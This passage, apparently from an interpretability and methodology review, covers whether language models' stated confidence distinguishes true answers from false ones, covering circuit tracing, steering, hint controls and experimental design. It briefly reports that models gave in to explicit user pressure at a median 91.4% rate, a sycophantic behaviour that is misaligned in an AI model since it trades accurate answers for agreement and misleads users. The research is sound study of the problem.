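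The correction improved calibration in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's tests. For Qwen3-8B on trivia, it reduced the ECE of P(True) from 0.240 to 0.171 and raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853. When they averaged the corrected score with how often the model gave the same answer in repeated sampling, ECE fell to 0.097 and AUROC rose to 0.879.

But the correction doesn't make confidence much more truth-sensitive within a question. The total β is almost the same whichever answer is the main one, so dividing by it shrinks all the question's ratings by a similar factor. In the Volvo example, "Volvo Buses" was rated 0.039 higher than "BMW" before the correction and about 0.01 higher after it. The higher AUROC comes largely from differences between questions, since β tends to be larger for those the model gets wrong.

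Dividing by β helps a person decide whether to trust an answer. It doesn't help an experimenter test whether confidence depends on correctness, because it can't create a contrast that wasn't there, and it can hide a real one by making it look smaller on questions where β is large. It is therefore better to report the raw contrast as well, and to use β as a sign that the model may not know the answer.

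### Separating deference from recognition

In a hint, someone usually vouches for a claim rather than just mentioning it. If a model's confidence in "politician" rises after it reads that an encyclopedia lists Feilden as a politician, the rise may come from the answer being correct or from the encyclopedia's authority.

Deference is compatible with ownership bias, in which models stated *less* confidence in an answer when it appeared in the user's message. In the ownership bias experiment, the user only presented an answer and asked about it. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the user believed the answer or had checked it.

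Kim and colleagues found a fairly direct sign of deference. They wrote pairs of evidence passages that both contained the correct answer but differed in strength. In one type of pair, one passage came from a respected authority and the other from an anonymous online post. The models stated significantly higher confidence with the stronger evidence, but they weren't always more accurate with it. When the passages differed in source or in detail, the models were more accurate with the weaker evidence.

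The control that separates deference from recognition is a false hint in the same words. The experimenter changes only the answer, so that the encyclopedia now lists Feilden as a priest, and asks about "priest". In this invented example, the model rates each answer with and without its hint:

| Rated answer | No hint | With hint | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician (true) | 40 | 75 | +35 |
| Priest (false) | 25 | 58 | +33 |

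The source raised confidence by 35 points when its hint was true and by 33 when it was false, so the hint's truth can account for only about two of the 35 points. An experimenter who tested only the true hint would have attributed all 35 to its truth. Before any hint, the model gave "politician" 15 points more than "priest", which could reflect knowledge or familiarity.

The hint should also be neutral in tone. When Wu correctly stated which response a model had chosen but explicitly pressured it to change, the 13 models tested gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. If a hint pushes this hard, whether its answer is correct would make little difference to the result.

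Deference isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a model is 75% confident in one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become:

(0.75 × 0.3) ÷ (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.56

The 19-point fall is the same whether the adviser is right or wrong this time. A rational model that doesn't know the answer should respond the same way to true and false hints from the same source.

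Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with this standard by giving it advice from an imaginary adviser. The prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, which varied from 50% to 100%. When the model couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. At that rate, confidence in the example would fall by about 48 points, to 27%. Supporting advice changed the model's confidence by only 1.1 times the correct amount.

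Most of the opposing advice was wrong. The researchers set the difficulty so that Gemma would get about 75% of the questions right, and each question had only two options, so advice that opposed a correct answer had to be wrong. A large fall in confidence after a hint is therefore weak evidence that the hint was true, or that the model recognised it as true.

The same design could provide the missing control without new prompts. Opposing advice is true exactly when the model's first answer was wrong, and its wording is the same whether it is true or false. If true advice lowered confidence more than false advice did among answers that started with equal confidence, deference to the adviser alone could not explain the difference.

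## What happens inside the model when its answer is replaced?

Zhao and colleagues designed truth injection to find the parts of a network that raise stated confidence. They found a small set, mostly in the later layers, that accounts for most of the confidence change on the questions they studied. But they found the same parts when they replaced the model's answer with a false one, so these parts don't specifically detect truth. Weakening these parts greatly improved calibration, though the model would get some of the best calibration scores by giving nearly every answer the same low rating.

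### Tracing the change through the network

A language model processes text in layers, 36 in Qwen2.5-3B and 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the information at one position. Every head and block adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and blocks as components and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. Qwen2.5-3B has 527,743 edges and Llama-3.2-3B has 693,267.

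The direct way to test an edge is to run the conversation in which the model said "architect", but swap in the signal that the edge carries when the answer is "politician". If TSLD, the model's preference for high confidence numbers, drops a lot, the edge matters. Doing this half a million times for every question would take far too long, so Zhao and colleagues estimated the results with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. For an edge from component a to component b:

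score(a → b) = (1/5) × Σ gₖ × (output of a with "architect" − output of a with "politician")

Here gₖ is the gradient, meaning how much TSLD would change for a small change in b's input. The method averages it over five points on a path between the two runs.

Suppose a's output is 2 units higher with "architect" than with "politician", and the five gradients are 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Their average is 0.3, so the edge scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, meaning it accounts for roughly 0.6 of the difference in TSLD. Real outputs are long lists of numbers, so the method multiplies them by the gradients entry by entry and adds the results. It uses five points because a component can saturate, so that increasing its input further no longer changes its output. A gradient measured only at the "architect" end might then be zero, and the edge would wrongly score 0.

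Zhao and colleagues added up the scores of the edges touching each component, then averaged each component's total over the sharp-fall group, the questions on which the correct answer lowered confidence most. They call the network of high-scoring components the *Confidence Mover Circuit*.

In Qwen2.5-3B, nearly all the top components are MLP blocks in layers 24 to 35, the last third of the network. Llama's list is more mixed, with two attention heads in layers 13 and 14, several later MLP blocks and a few very early ones. Within each model, the lists are similar across datasets. Eight of Qwen's top ten components on PopQA are also in the top ten on both MMLU and NQOpen, as are seven of Llama's. Results were similar in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, where PopQA and NQOpen shared nine of their top ten components.

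### Removing the parts

An attribution score is only an estimate, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the network. They first kept only the highest-scoring edges and measured how much of the gap between the two conversations survived:

faithfulness = (TSLD with circuit only − TSLD with "politician") ÷ (TSLD with "architect" − TSLD with "politician")

With 2,000 to 3,000 edges, less than 0.6% of the total, faithfulness passed 70%. It levelled off above 85% as they added more. They then did the reverse and removed the top 3,000 edges from the full network:

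| Model | Dataset | TSLD before | Fall after removal | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 10.05 | 7.92 | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen | 9.68 | 7.25 | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 4.79 | 3.56 | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | 4.55 | 3.37 | 74.1% |

For Qwen on PopQA, removing the edges lowered TSLD about as much as inserting the correct answer did (the paper gives both 7.07 and 8.50). This is good evidence that the search found the main route by which the answer affects the confidence number.

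In a third test, Zhao and colleagues replaced a whole component's activity at the final position, where the model is about to write its confidence, with its activity from the "politician" conversation. The component with the largest effect was the MLP block in layer 30 in Qwen and an attention head in layer 14 in Llama. Replacing the top ten components together lowered Qwen's TSLD by 8.5, much less than 20.3, the sum of their separate effects, so the components overlap in what they do.

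Several of Llama's early MLP blocks had no effect when swapped alone, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that these blocks only relay information. But the test swapped them at the final position, where the text is the same in both conversations and little information about the answer has arrived by the first few layers, so it was unlikely to show an effect. An early block could still matter a great deal by processing the words of the answer, where the two conversations differ. Swapping the early blocks there would be a fairer test.

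The circuit's location is also less surprising because a search that scores effects on the next token tends to find late components. Whatever affects the next token has to reach the final position by the last layer. It is more informative to ask whether the components change with the kind of answer.

### The same circuit for true and false answers

Zhao and colleagues repeated the search with each of the four replacements from their answer-substitution control, which all lowered confidence by a similar amount. They then counted how many of the original top ten components came up again:

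| Replacement for "architect" | Top ten components shared with the gold answer's list |
|---|---|
| Politician (gold answer) | 10 |
| Political leader (another correct wording) | 9 |
| Priest (plausible wrong answer) | 10 |
| Board game (unrelated text) | 7 |

Replacing the true answer with the false answer "priest" gave the same ten components, so the circuit can't be detecting whether the answer is correct. Rewording the confidence question changed the list more than replacing the answer did.

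Small differences in these counts, such as nine shared components rather than ten, probably mean little. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits from this family of methods are unstable, because scores vary from one input to the next and selecting a fixed number of top-scoring components magnifies the variation. But such variation would normally make two lists less alike, so it doesn't explain the perfect match for "priest".

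However, the method produces part of the match. Every comparison has the same "architect" conversation on one side, so half of each score's difference term is the same whatever the replacement. This may be why seven components remained even for "board game". A stricter test would also change the original answer.

The questions on which the correct answer *raised* confidence have a separate circuit, which shares none of the original ten components. It includes many attention heads, some of them in layers 26, 28 and 35. Without a control using false answers, there is no evidence that this circuit is any more specific to truth than the first.

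### How separate is confidence from factual recall?

Zhao and colleagues also searched for a factual recall circuit in Qwen2.5-3B. They used the same PopQA questions and the same method, but traced the logit of the answer instead of TSLD. The two top-ten lists shared three of their 17 distinct components, a Jaccard overlap of 0.18. The top-twenty lists shared seven components, an overlap of 0.21. The edge scores were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.004, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation.

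They take this as evidence that the model produces its stated confidence largely separately from the computation that handles facts. On this view, the model has some internal measure of its uncertainty, but the confidence circuit does not pass this measure on and may add a high default rating.

Whether three shared components is a low number depends on the comparison. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 MLP blocks and 576 attention heads, and two random lists of ten from all 612 would share 0.16 components on average, so three is high by comparison. But nine of the ten confidence components are MLP blocks, and two random lists of ten MLP blocks would share 2.8 on average, which is close to three.

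The tasks also have different outputs, a word such as "politician" for one and a number for the other, so even a model that reported its uncertainty perfectly might use different late components for each. And the questions all come from the sharp-fall group, which contains only wrong answers, so the "factual recall" circuit comes from cases where recall had failed. The low overlap is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' explanation but is weak evidence for it.

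### Turning the circuit down

If these components inflate confidence, weakening them should reduce overconfidence. Zhao and colleagues weakened the top ten components in two ways and tested on every question in each dataset.

*Mean ablation* replaces each component's activity at the final position with a fixed average, taken from conversations in which the correct answer had been inserted. *Steering* is milder. It keeps the activity but subtracts a fixed "overconfidence" direction from it, multiplied by a strength α. Both use the sharp-fall group to work out the average or direction, then apply it unchanged to every question. These are the results on PopQA:

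| Setting | Llama ECE | Llama Brier | Qwen ECE | Qwen Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Steering, α = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | 0.145 | 0.146 |
| Steering, α = 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Mean ablation cut Llama's calibration error by 97%, but a model could score about as well without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets 20% of the questions right and states 20% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Llama's scores after mean ablation were 0.018 and 0.161.

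This comparison depends on Llama's accuracy being close to 20%. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) reports 19.2% for the same model on 500 PopQA questions, with a 95% interval of 16.0% to 22.9%. Its prompts included worked examples, so accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' setup may differ a little. If accuracy is within that interval, a constant forecast equal to it would have a Brier score between 0.134 and 0.177.

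The steering results allow a second check. If a model gives every answer the same confidence c and gets a share p of them right, its ECE is the distance between c and p, and:

Brier = p(1 − p) + ECE²

Solving this for p with Llama's scores gives 20.1% for mean ablation, 20.1% for α = 0.6, 20.4% for α = 0.7 and 20.3% for α = 0.8. These four estimates are close to each other and to the independent measurement. Nearly constant ratings would produce this agreement, though it doesn't prove that the ratings were constant.

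This is also to be expected because the ten components carry most of the answer's influence on the confidence number, and mean ablation sets them to the same values for every question. Those values come from conversations with low confidence, which suits PopQA because the model is usually wrong there. On MMLU, where a low rating suits fewer answers, mean ablation reduced Llama's ECE only from 0.171 to 0.166.

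Strong steering (α = 0.8) seems to have pushed almost all of Qwen's ratings to the bottom of the scale. ECE and Brier are both 0.170, and the two are equal when a model rates every answer at zero, because both then equal the share of correct answers. On NQOpen they are also nearly equal, at 0.201 and 0.204.

The milder setting, α = 0.5, did better. Llama's Brier score was 0.146, about 0.015 below the constant forecast. Qwen's was 0.130, compared with about 0.141 for a constant forecast at 17%, the accuracy implied by the zero ratings. These ratings must have been higher, on the whole, for correct answers than for wrong ones. But question difficulty alone could explain that difference, and it may have existed before steering, hidden because the ratings were too high overall.

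The MMLU result can be judged without estimating the models' accuracy, because saying "50%" after every answer always gives a Brier score of 0.25. With steering, Qwen's best score was 0.263, which is worse, and Llama's was 0.242, which is barely better.

### Why better calibration need not mean more truth-sensitivity

The Brier score has a standard breakdown that separates the two things steering could improve:

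Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is how much accuracy differs between answers with high and low confidence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of answers the model gets right. A constant forecast equal to p has perfect reliability but no resolution.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* applied this breakdown to Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than a measure based on agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Stated confidence looked well calibrated mainly because it stayed near the models' average accuracy.

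Zhao and colleagues' own comparison with simpler methods makes the same problem visible. Platt scaling takes the ratings a model has already given and converts them with an S-shaped curve, fitted on questions with known answers. It looks at nothing inside the model, and if higher ratings stay higher after the conversion, AUROC doesn't change. These are the ECEs:

| Model and dataset | No correction | Platt scaling | Mean ablation | Best steering |
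|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.016 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.088 |

Platt scaling performed best every time, so ECE can fall a lot without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues present steering as a complement to such methods and don't claim it outperforms them. They evaluated it with ECE, Brier scores and calibration curves. Comparing AUROC before and after steering would show whether the ranking of answers improved.

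Even a higher AUROC wouldn't show that confidence had become more sensitive to the truth for a given question. Steering subtracts the same direction whether the committed answer is "politician" or "priest", so to a first approximation it should lower confidence in both by the same amount and leave the correctness contrast unchanged. Zhao and colleagues could test this by rerunning their answer-substitution control with steering on.

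### Confidence as a judgement of fit

Kumaran and colleagues looked at an earlier stage, asking when a model works out its confidence. They studied mainly Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model than the two in the truth injection study. The model might work out its confidence only when it reaches the request for it. Or it might do so automatically just after the answer, before the text has mentioned confidence, and retrieve the result later.

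The experiments favour the second explanation. Changing the activity at the line break immediately after the answer, in layers 21 to 25, raised or lowered the confidence that the model later stated. The same kind of change one token later had no effect. At the position where the model writes its confidence, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35, as if the information had moved there from the line break.

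In another test, researchers copied the model's activity at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The model's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the text had not changed. Copying in the other direction raised it. Copying between two questions with similar confidence had a much smaller effect, so the activity there seems to represent confidence itself and not only the content of the answer.

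A further experiment blocked attention between particular positions. With a short prompt, stopping the final position from receiving information from the line break changed up to about 21% of the ratings. Stopping it from receiving information directly from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Blocking information from the answer to the line break in earlier layers changed about 20%. Information therefore seems to travel mainly from the answer to the line break, and from there to the confidence number.

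If confidence starts from the words of the answer, replacing "architect" should change it, as truth injection did in Zhao and colleagues' selected questions. The parts of the model examined in the two studies also fit together, because Zhao and colleagues' component tests covered the last step of this route.

It is harder to establish what the stored signal represents. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activity at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than simply reporting how easily it produced the words. The experiments are stronger evidence against the simple version of the fluency explanation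 than for fit, because the rest of the signal could represent several other things.

A model can judge how well an answer fits without judging whether it is true. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 on TriviaQA, so its self-evaluation was at least somewhat informative. But a model with a false belief about Feilden would judge both "politician" and "priest" a worse fit than "architect", which matches the falls in TSLD in the substitution control. The result for "board game" doesn't match, because it fits the question far worse than "priest" but lowered TSLD only slightly more.

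### Confidence as readiness to commit

The evidence that stated confidence expresses readiness to commit comes from a two-step experiment by Kumaran. A model first answers a question and rates its confidence. In a separate step, it sees its answer again and chooses whether to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". He scored how well the rating predicted each outcome:

gap = AUROC for the later choice − AUROC for correctness

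The gap for ratings in words was between +0.05 and +0.26 across four non-reasoning models and two datasets, while the gap for the probability of the chosen option was close to zero. The gap for stated confidence was about as large in reasoning models, with a median of +0.16.

A positive gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its rating will predict the choice perfectly but correctness imperfectly. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could predict. What remained still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, where 0.5 is chance). This supports the view that stated confidence includes a separate element of commitment, provided that the option probabilities capture most of the model's information about its accuracy.

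The model's internal activity also separated its later choice from correctness. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe reading the position just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had received any instruction about choosing. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions (cosine −0.01). At the end of the question, before the answer, the probe for the choice reached 0.68, so most of the information about the choice appeared only once there was an answer.

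Kumaran also moved Gemma 4's activity along the part of the confidence direction unrelated to option probability. Pushing it towards low confidence made the model say "I don't know" more often, which is evidence of a causal link.

These results strengthen the earlier suggestion that confidence falls after a replacement because the model is less committed to the new answer. A model may have little commitment, in this sense, to an answer that someone has placed in its turn, so the term differs from Zhao and colleagues' use of it.

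Readiness to commit is also somewhat related to truth. In every combination of model and dataset that Kumaran tested, the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. He says that stated confidence still carries some information about correctness. This fits Kim and Kang's small positive contrast better than it fits the slightly negative one in Zhao and colleagues' control.

*Not One Belief* (2026) found a related pattern in conversations where a user tries to persuade the model. Before the user's message, an internal probe ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.848. After the message, the AUROC fell to 0.649 because the probe now tracked the answer the model kept rather than the correct one.

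Another result is harder to reconcile with Kumaran's account. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, using a "commit" direction connected with whether a model backtracks in its reasoning. Pushing the models' internal activity along this direction moved stated confidence by less than one point on a 0–9 scale, while a direction made for confidence moved it by more than two points in most of the tests that lowered confidence. The two studies may be measuring different kinds of commitment, since sticking to a line of reasoning isn't the same as giving a finished answer to a user.

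### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) comes closest to Zhao and colleagues' view that the model has useful information about its accuracy but doesn't express it. Miao and Ungar studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and another predicted its stated confidence. Both worked fairly well, but their directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04.

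In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are normally almost perpendicular, so the result means that the directions are largely unrelated, not that they conflict. A second method, which compared average activity for high and low values of each quantity, gave a weak positive relation in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B (+0.26). When the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the relation was strongly negative in another layer (−0.63).

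Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' fixed shift, this method can lower confidence on one question and raise it on another, so the improvement can't be explained by the model stating the same confidence every time.

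Miao and Ungar's method still can't make confidence depend on the answer. The probe reads the model's activity at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, and the confidence prompt has the model rate how likely it is to solve the problem, without showing it an answer. If someone applied the resulting rating to "politician" and "priest", both would get the same number. Miao and Ungar also scored the ratings against each question's average accuracy, not against individual answers. Their results are good evidence that a model's activity contains information about which questions it can answer, but they don't show whether that activity also distinguishes a true answer from a false one to the same question, or whether the model could express the difference.

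## How can a test separate correctness from the other causes?

Testing whether a model's stated confidence distinguishes true answers from false ones requires more replacements than truth injection makes. The design below combines the controls from earlier sections. It supplies true and false answers both to questions the model got wrong and to questions it got right, and it keeps every question regardless of how the confidence changes.

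### The design

Suppose a researcher has 2,200 questions about where British people were born, and a model gets half of them right. All the names and numbers in this example are invented. Birthplaces suit the test because, unlike occupations, each person has only one. The researcher prepares these versions of the model's turn:

| Version | Born in Bradford, model said "Leeds" | Born in Norwich, model said "Norwich" |
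|---|---|---|
| Original answer, re-supplied | Leeds | Norwich |
| Original answer, reworded | Leeds, England | Norwich, England |
| Correct answer | Bradford | Same as the original |
| Correct answer, reworded | Bradford, England | Same as the reworded original |
| Three wrong answers | Sheffield, Hull, Derby | Ipswich, Lincoln, Exeter |

Each version goes into a separate copy of the conversation, followed by the same confidence question. That makes seven ratings for each question the model got wrong and five for each one it got right, or 13,200 in all.

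Re-supplying the original answer tests the editing procedure, because the rating should stay the same. If it doesn't, the editing has changed something else, such as a space or a hidden formatting tag. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a similar "null test", which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference.

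Kaplan also checks that his test can detect a change, by altering models to different degrees. A simpler check here is to take a few hundred extra questions, add a passage that states the person's birthplace, and compare the ratings for the true answer and a false one. The gap should be large. If it isn't, the confidence question is probably too insensitive to detect a difference, and a small gap in the main test would mean little. Kim and Kang used unrelated answers for a similar purpose, but a model could give an unrelated answer a low rating and still be unable to express doubt about a believable mistake.

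### How to choose the wrong answers

The wrong answers should resemble the correct one in four ways.

All the answers should be of the same type, in this case towns in the same country. The researcher should also check that no wrong answer contains the true birthplace or is another name for it.

**Length.** The answers should have the same number of tokens in the tested model's tokenizer, and the same format.

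**Familiarity.** The towns should be about equally well known, judged by population or by how often they appear in the dataset. Using each town as both a right and a wrong answer removes any remaining difference. With three wrong answers per question, this requires blocks of four questions, in which the correct answer to each question is a wrong answer to the other three. For example, the correct answers in one block could be Bradford, Sheffield, Hull and Derby.

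Each block should contain only questions the model got right or only questions it got wrong, because the analysis treats the two groups separately. If the model got a question wrong, its original answer must not be among the substitutes for that question.

**Token probability.** The researcher measures each answer's probability at the point where the model wrote its original answer, and chooses blocks in which the four towns have similar values. The researcher has to use the original prompt, because two answers can be well matched in one prompt and badly matched in another. Kim and Kang measured the typical token probability of the same answers in different prompts, and the average was 0.149 after a bare question but 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own changed the average by only 0.048 after the bare question, but lowered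 it by 0.458 after the original prompt.

Matching on probability works best for questions the model got wrong, because the correct answer and other wrong answers often have similarly low probabilities. When the model was right, the correct answer usually has the highest probability, so no false answer can match it. *The Confounder Trap* (2026), which covers causal inference from text, gives the general condition that any value of the features an analyst adjusts for must be possible both with and without the treatment. Where that condition fails, the analyst has to guess what the missing cases would look like to make a statistical adjustment.

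### What matching can't fix

"Bradford" and "Sheffield" are still different words, however well they are matched. Political scientists have the same problem when they study, for example, how negative campaign advertisements affect turnout. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023) calls negativity a *latent treatment*, meaning that an experimenter can change it only by changing the text, which may change other things too. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) likewise notes that experimenters can usually randomize texts but not the properties inside them.

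Randomly assigning texts to readers doesn't separate the effect of one feature of a text from the effects of its other features. In one of Fong and Grimmer's invented examples, negative advertisements lower turnout by 8 percentage points, but a comparison of randomly assigned advertisements gives a drop of 10.7 points. The estimate is off because the negative advertisements also differ from the others in how often they focus on policy, which also affects turnout.

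Correctness is also a latent treatment. Using each town as both a right and a wrong answer helps, because the same word is then sometimes true and sometimes false, but the question changes too. Texts about someone born in Bradford will also mention Bradford more often than Sheffield, so a model might give "Bradford" more confidence because the person's name and the town's often appear together. No choice of wrong answers can fully remove that association, since the model learns the fact from those same texts. A positive contrast therefore shows that confidence responds to correct answers together with whatever usually accompanies them.

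Fong and Grimmer recommend using many different texts for each condition. In an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, they used 100 versions of the key passage. To check whether references to past dates might explain the passage's effect, they later measured which texts contained dates and adjusted for them. The estimated effect fell only slightly, from 5.23 to 4.74 points on a 100-point scale. Truth injection already uses varied texts, because every question has its own answers. If a critic suggests that the model prefers large cities, the researcher can add population to the analysis without running the experiment again.

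The model may also fill in details that the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o-mini play a shopper and varied only the price of a product. When that price was higher, the model also guessed that a competing product cost more and that the shopper had paid more last time. Stating the competing price caused a new problem, because simulated shoppers then bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor.

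Explaining the experiment to the model worked better. When models were told that the price was drawn at random, their prediction errors fell by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert forecaster, which may account for some of the improvement.

Truth injection doesn't tell the model how the answer was chosen, so a model might take "Sheffield" in its own turn as a sign that it had a good reason to give that answer. An extra run could include a notice that the answer was picked at random from one correct and three wrong answers. If the contrast grows a lot, such assumptions were probably hiding some of the model's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The extra run shouldn't replace the main one, because ordinary conversations contain no such notice and because the notice tells the model that only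 a quarter of the answers are correct.

### What the ratings show

Suppose the experiment gives these mean ratings out of 100:

| Version | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 84 | 91 |
| Original answer, re-supplied | 84 | 91 |
| Original answer, reworded | 82 | 89 |
| Correct answer | 71 | 91 |
| Correct answer, reworded | 69 | 89 |
| Wrong answers, average of three | 68 | 64 |

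The null test passed, since re-supplying the original answer did not change the model's confidence. On questions the model got wrong, inserting the correct answer lowered confidence by 13 points, and truth injection alone would measure only this drop. Inserting wrong answers lowered it by 16 points, so the correctness contrast, which is the first change minus the second, is +3 points.

Adding "England" lowers the model's stated confidence by two points whether the answer is right or wrong. That drop is small, but so is the contrast. Comparing "Bradford, England" with plain "Sheffield" would have reduced the contrast to +1, so the two answers need the same format.

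On questions the model got right, the correct answer scores 27 points more than the wrong ones. Much of this gap may come from the model preferring its own answer, which on these questions is also the correct one. On questions the model got wrong, its own answer scores 16 points more than other wrong answers. If the model's preference for its own answer is equally strong in both groups, correctness accounts for the remaining 27 − 16 = 11 points.

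The simpler calculation described earlier, which uses only the changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong, would give (−13 + 27) ÷ 2 = 7 points. This is the average of 3 and 11, so it doesn't show the difference between the groups. Replacing a wrong answer with another wrong answer makes it possible to separate them.

### A regression for correctness, source and likelihood

A regression can estimate these effects together and adjust for token probability. For the plainly worded answers, the model is:

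confidence = Q + T × correct + S × own + L × ln(probability) + error

Q is a separate baseline for each question, so the regression compares only answers to the same question. "Correct" is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. "Own", the source term, is 1 for the answer the model originally gave. T has a separate value for each of the two groups of questions.

Suppose one extra unit of log-probability, which means a probability about 2.7 times as high, adds two points of confidence. On questions the model got wrong, the correct answer averages 0.6 units more than the other wrong ones, and the model's own answer averages 4 units more. On questions it got right, its own answer averages 5 units more. The regression then gives:

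| Effect on confidence | Without likelihood | With likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, where the model was wrong | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Correct, where the model was right | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| The model's own answer | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| One unit of log-probability | not included | 2.0 |

For the first row, likelihood accounts for 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 of the three points. The researcher needs several wrong answers with different probabilities to estimate this contribution well. With only one wrong answer, the researcher would struggle to tell a preference for likely answers from a preference for the model's own answer, which is usually the most likely.

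The results should include both columns, because the second isn't necessarily better. Fong and Grimmer warn against adjusting for features that are consequences of the treatment, such as the tone of a negative advertisement. Token probability may be partly a consequence of the model having learned the correct answer.

### How certain is the contrast?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference for each question first and then working out the uncertainty of the average difference. This removes variation between easy and hard questions. Here, the difference for each question is its rating for the correct answer minus the average of its three wrong ones:

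standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of questions)

With a standard deviation of 34 points and 1,100 questions, the standard error is about 1.03 points. The 95% interval for the contrast of 3 points is therefore 1.0 to 5.0.

This formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions in the same block share answers. A *bootstrap* can allow for this. The researcher draws 275 blocks at random from the 275 in the group, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the contrast. Each block drawn must include all its ratings, from every model tested. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

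Treating related answers as independent can make results look much too precise. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Kim and Kang's intervals may be somewhat too narrow because they resampled individual pairs even though their five models answered many of the same questions.

Averaging repeated ratings reduces random noise. Miller advises against reducing it by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, because that changes the model's behavior. For studies with many models or prompts, the Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors and corrects for the number of comparisons.

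### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

If the contrast isn't significantly different from zero, confidence may still depend on correctness, because the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to support a claim of "no meaningful effect". Before running the experiment, the researcher chooses the smallest contrast that would matter. Five points is a reasonable choice here, because models often give confidence in steps of five or ten.

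The researcher then tests whether the contrast is significantly above −5 and significantly below +5:

(3 + 5) ÷ 1.03 = 7.8

(3 − 5) ÷ 1.03 = −1.9

The first figure must be above 1.645 and the second below −1.645. Both are, so the contrast on questions the model got wrong counts as negligible by this standard, although it is also significantly above zero. Equivalently, the 90% interval, here 1.3 to 4.7, must lie entirely between −5 and +5.

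Kim and Kang's contrast of 5.6 points would fail this test because its interval lies just above the limit. A researcher who had set the limit at ten points would call the same result negligible, so researchers have to choose the limit before they see the result.

### How many questions does the test need?

Kim and Kang's results give a rough idea of how much the difference varies between questions. Their 95% interval extends 0.006 either side of the average across 12,540 pairs, which implies a standard deviation of:

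0.006 ÷ 1.96 × √12,540 ≈ 0.34

That is 34 points on a 100-point scale. With s for this standard deviation and δ for the contrast of interest, the approximate number of questions for an 80% chance of success is:

to detect a contrast of δ: (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ δ²

to show that the contrast lies within ±δ: (1.645 + 1.28)² × s² ÷ δ²

| Contrast of interest | Questions to detect it | Questions to rule it out |
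|---|---|---|
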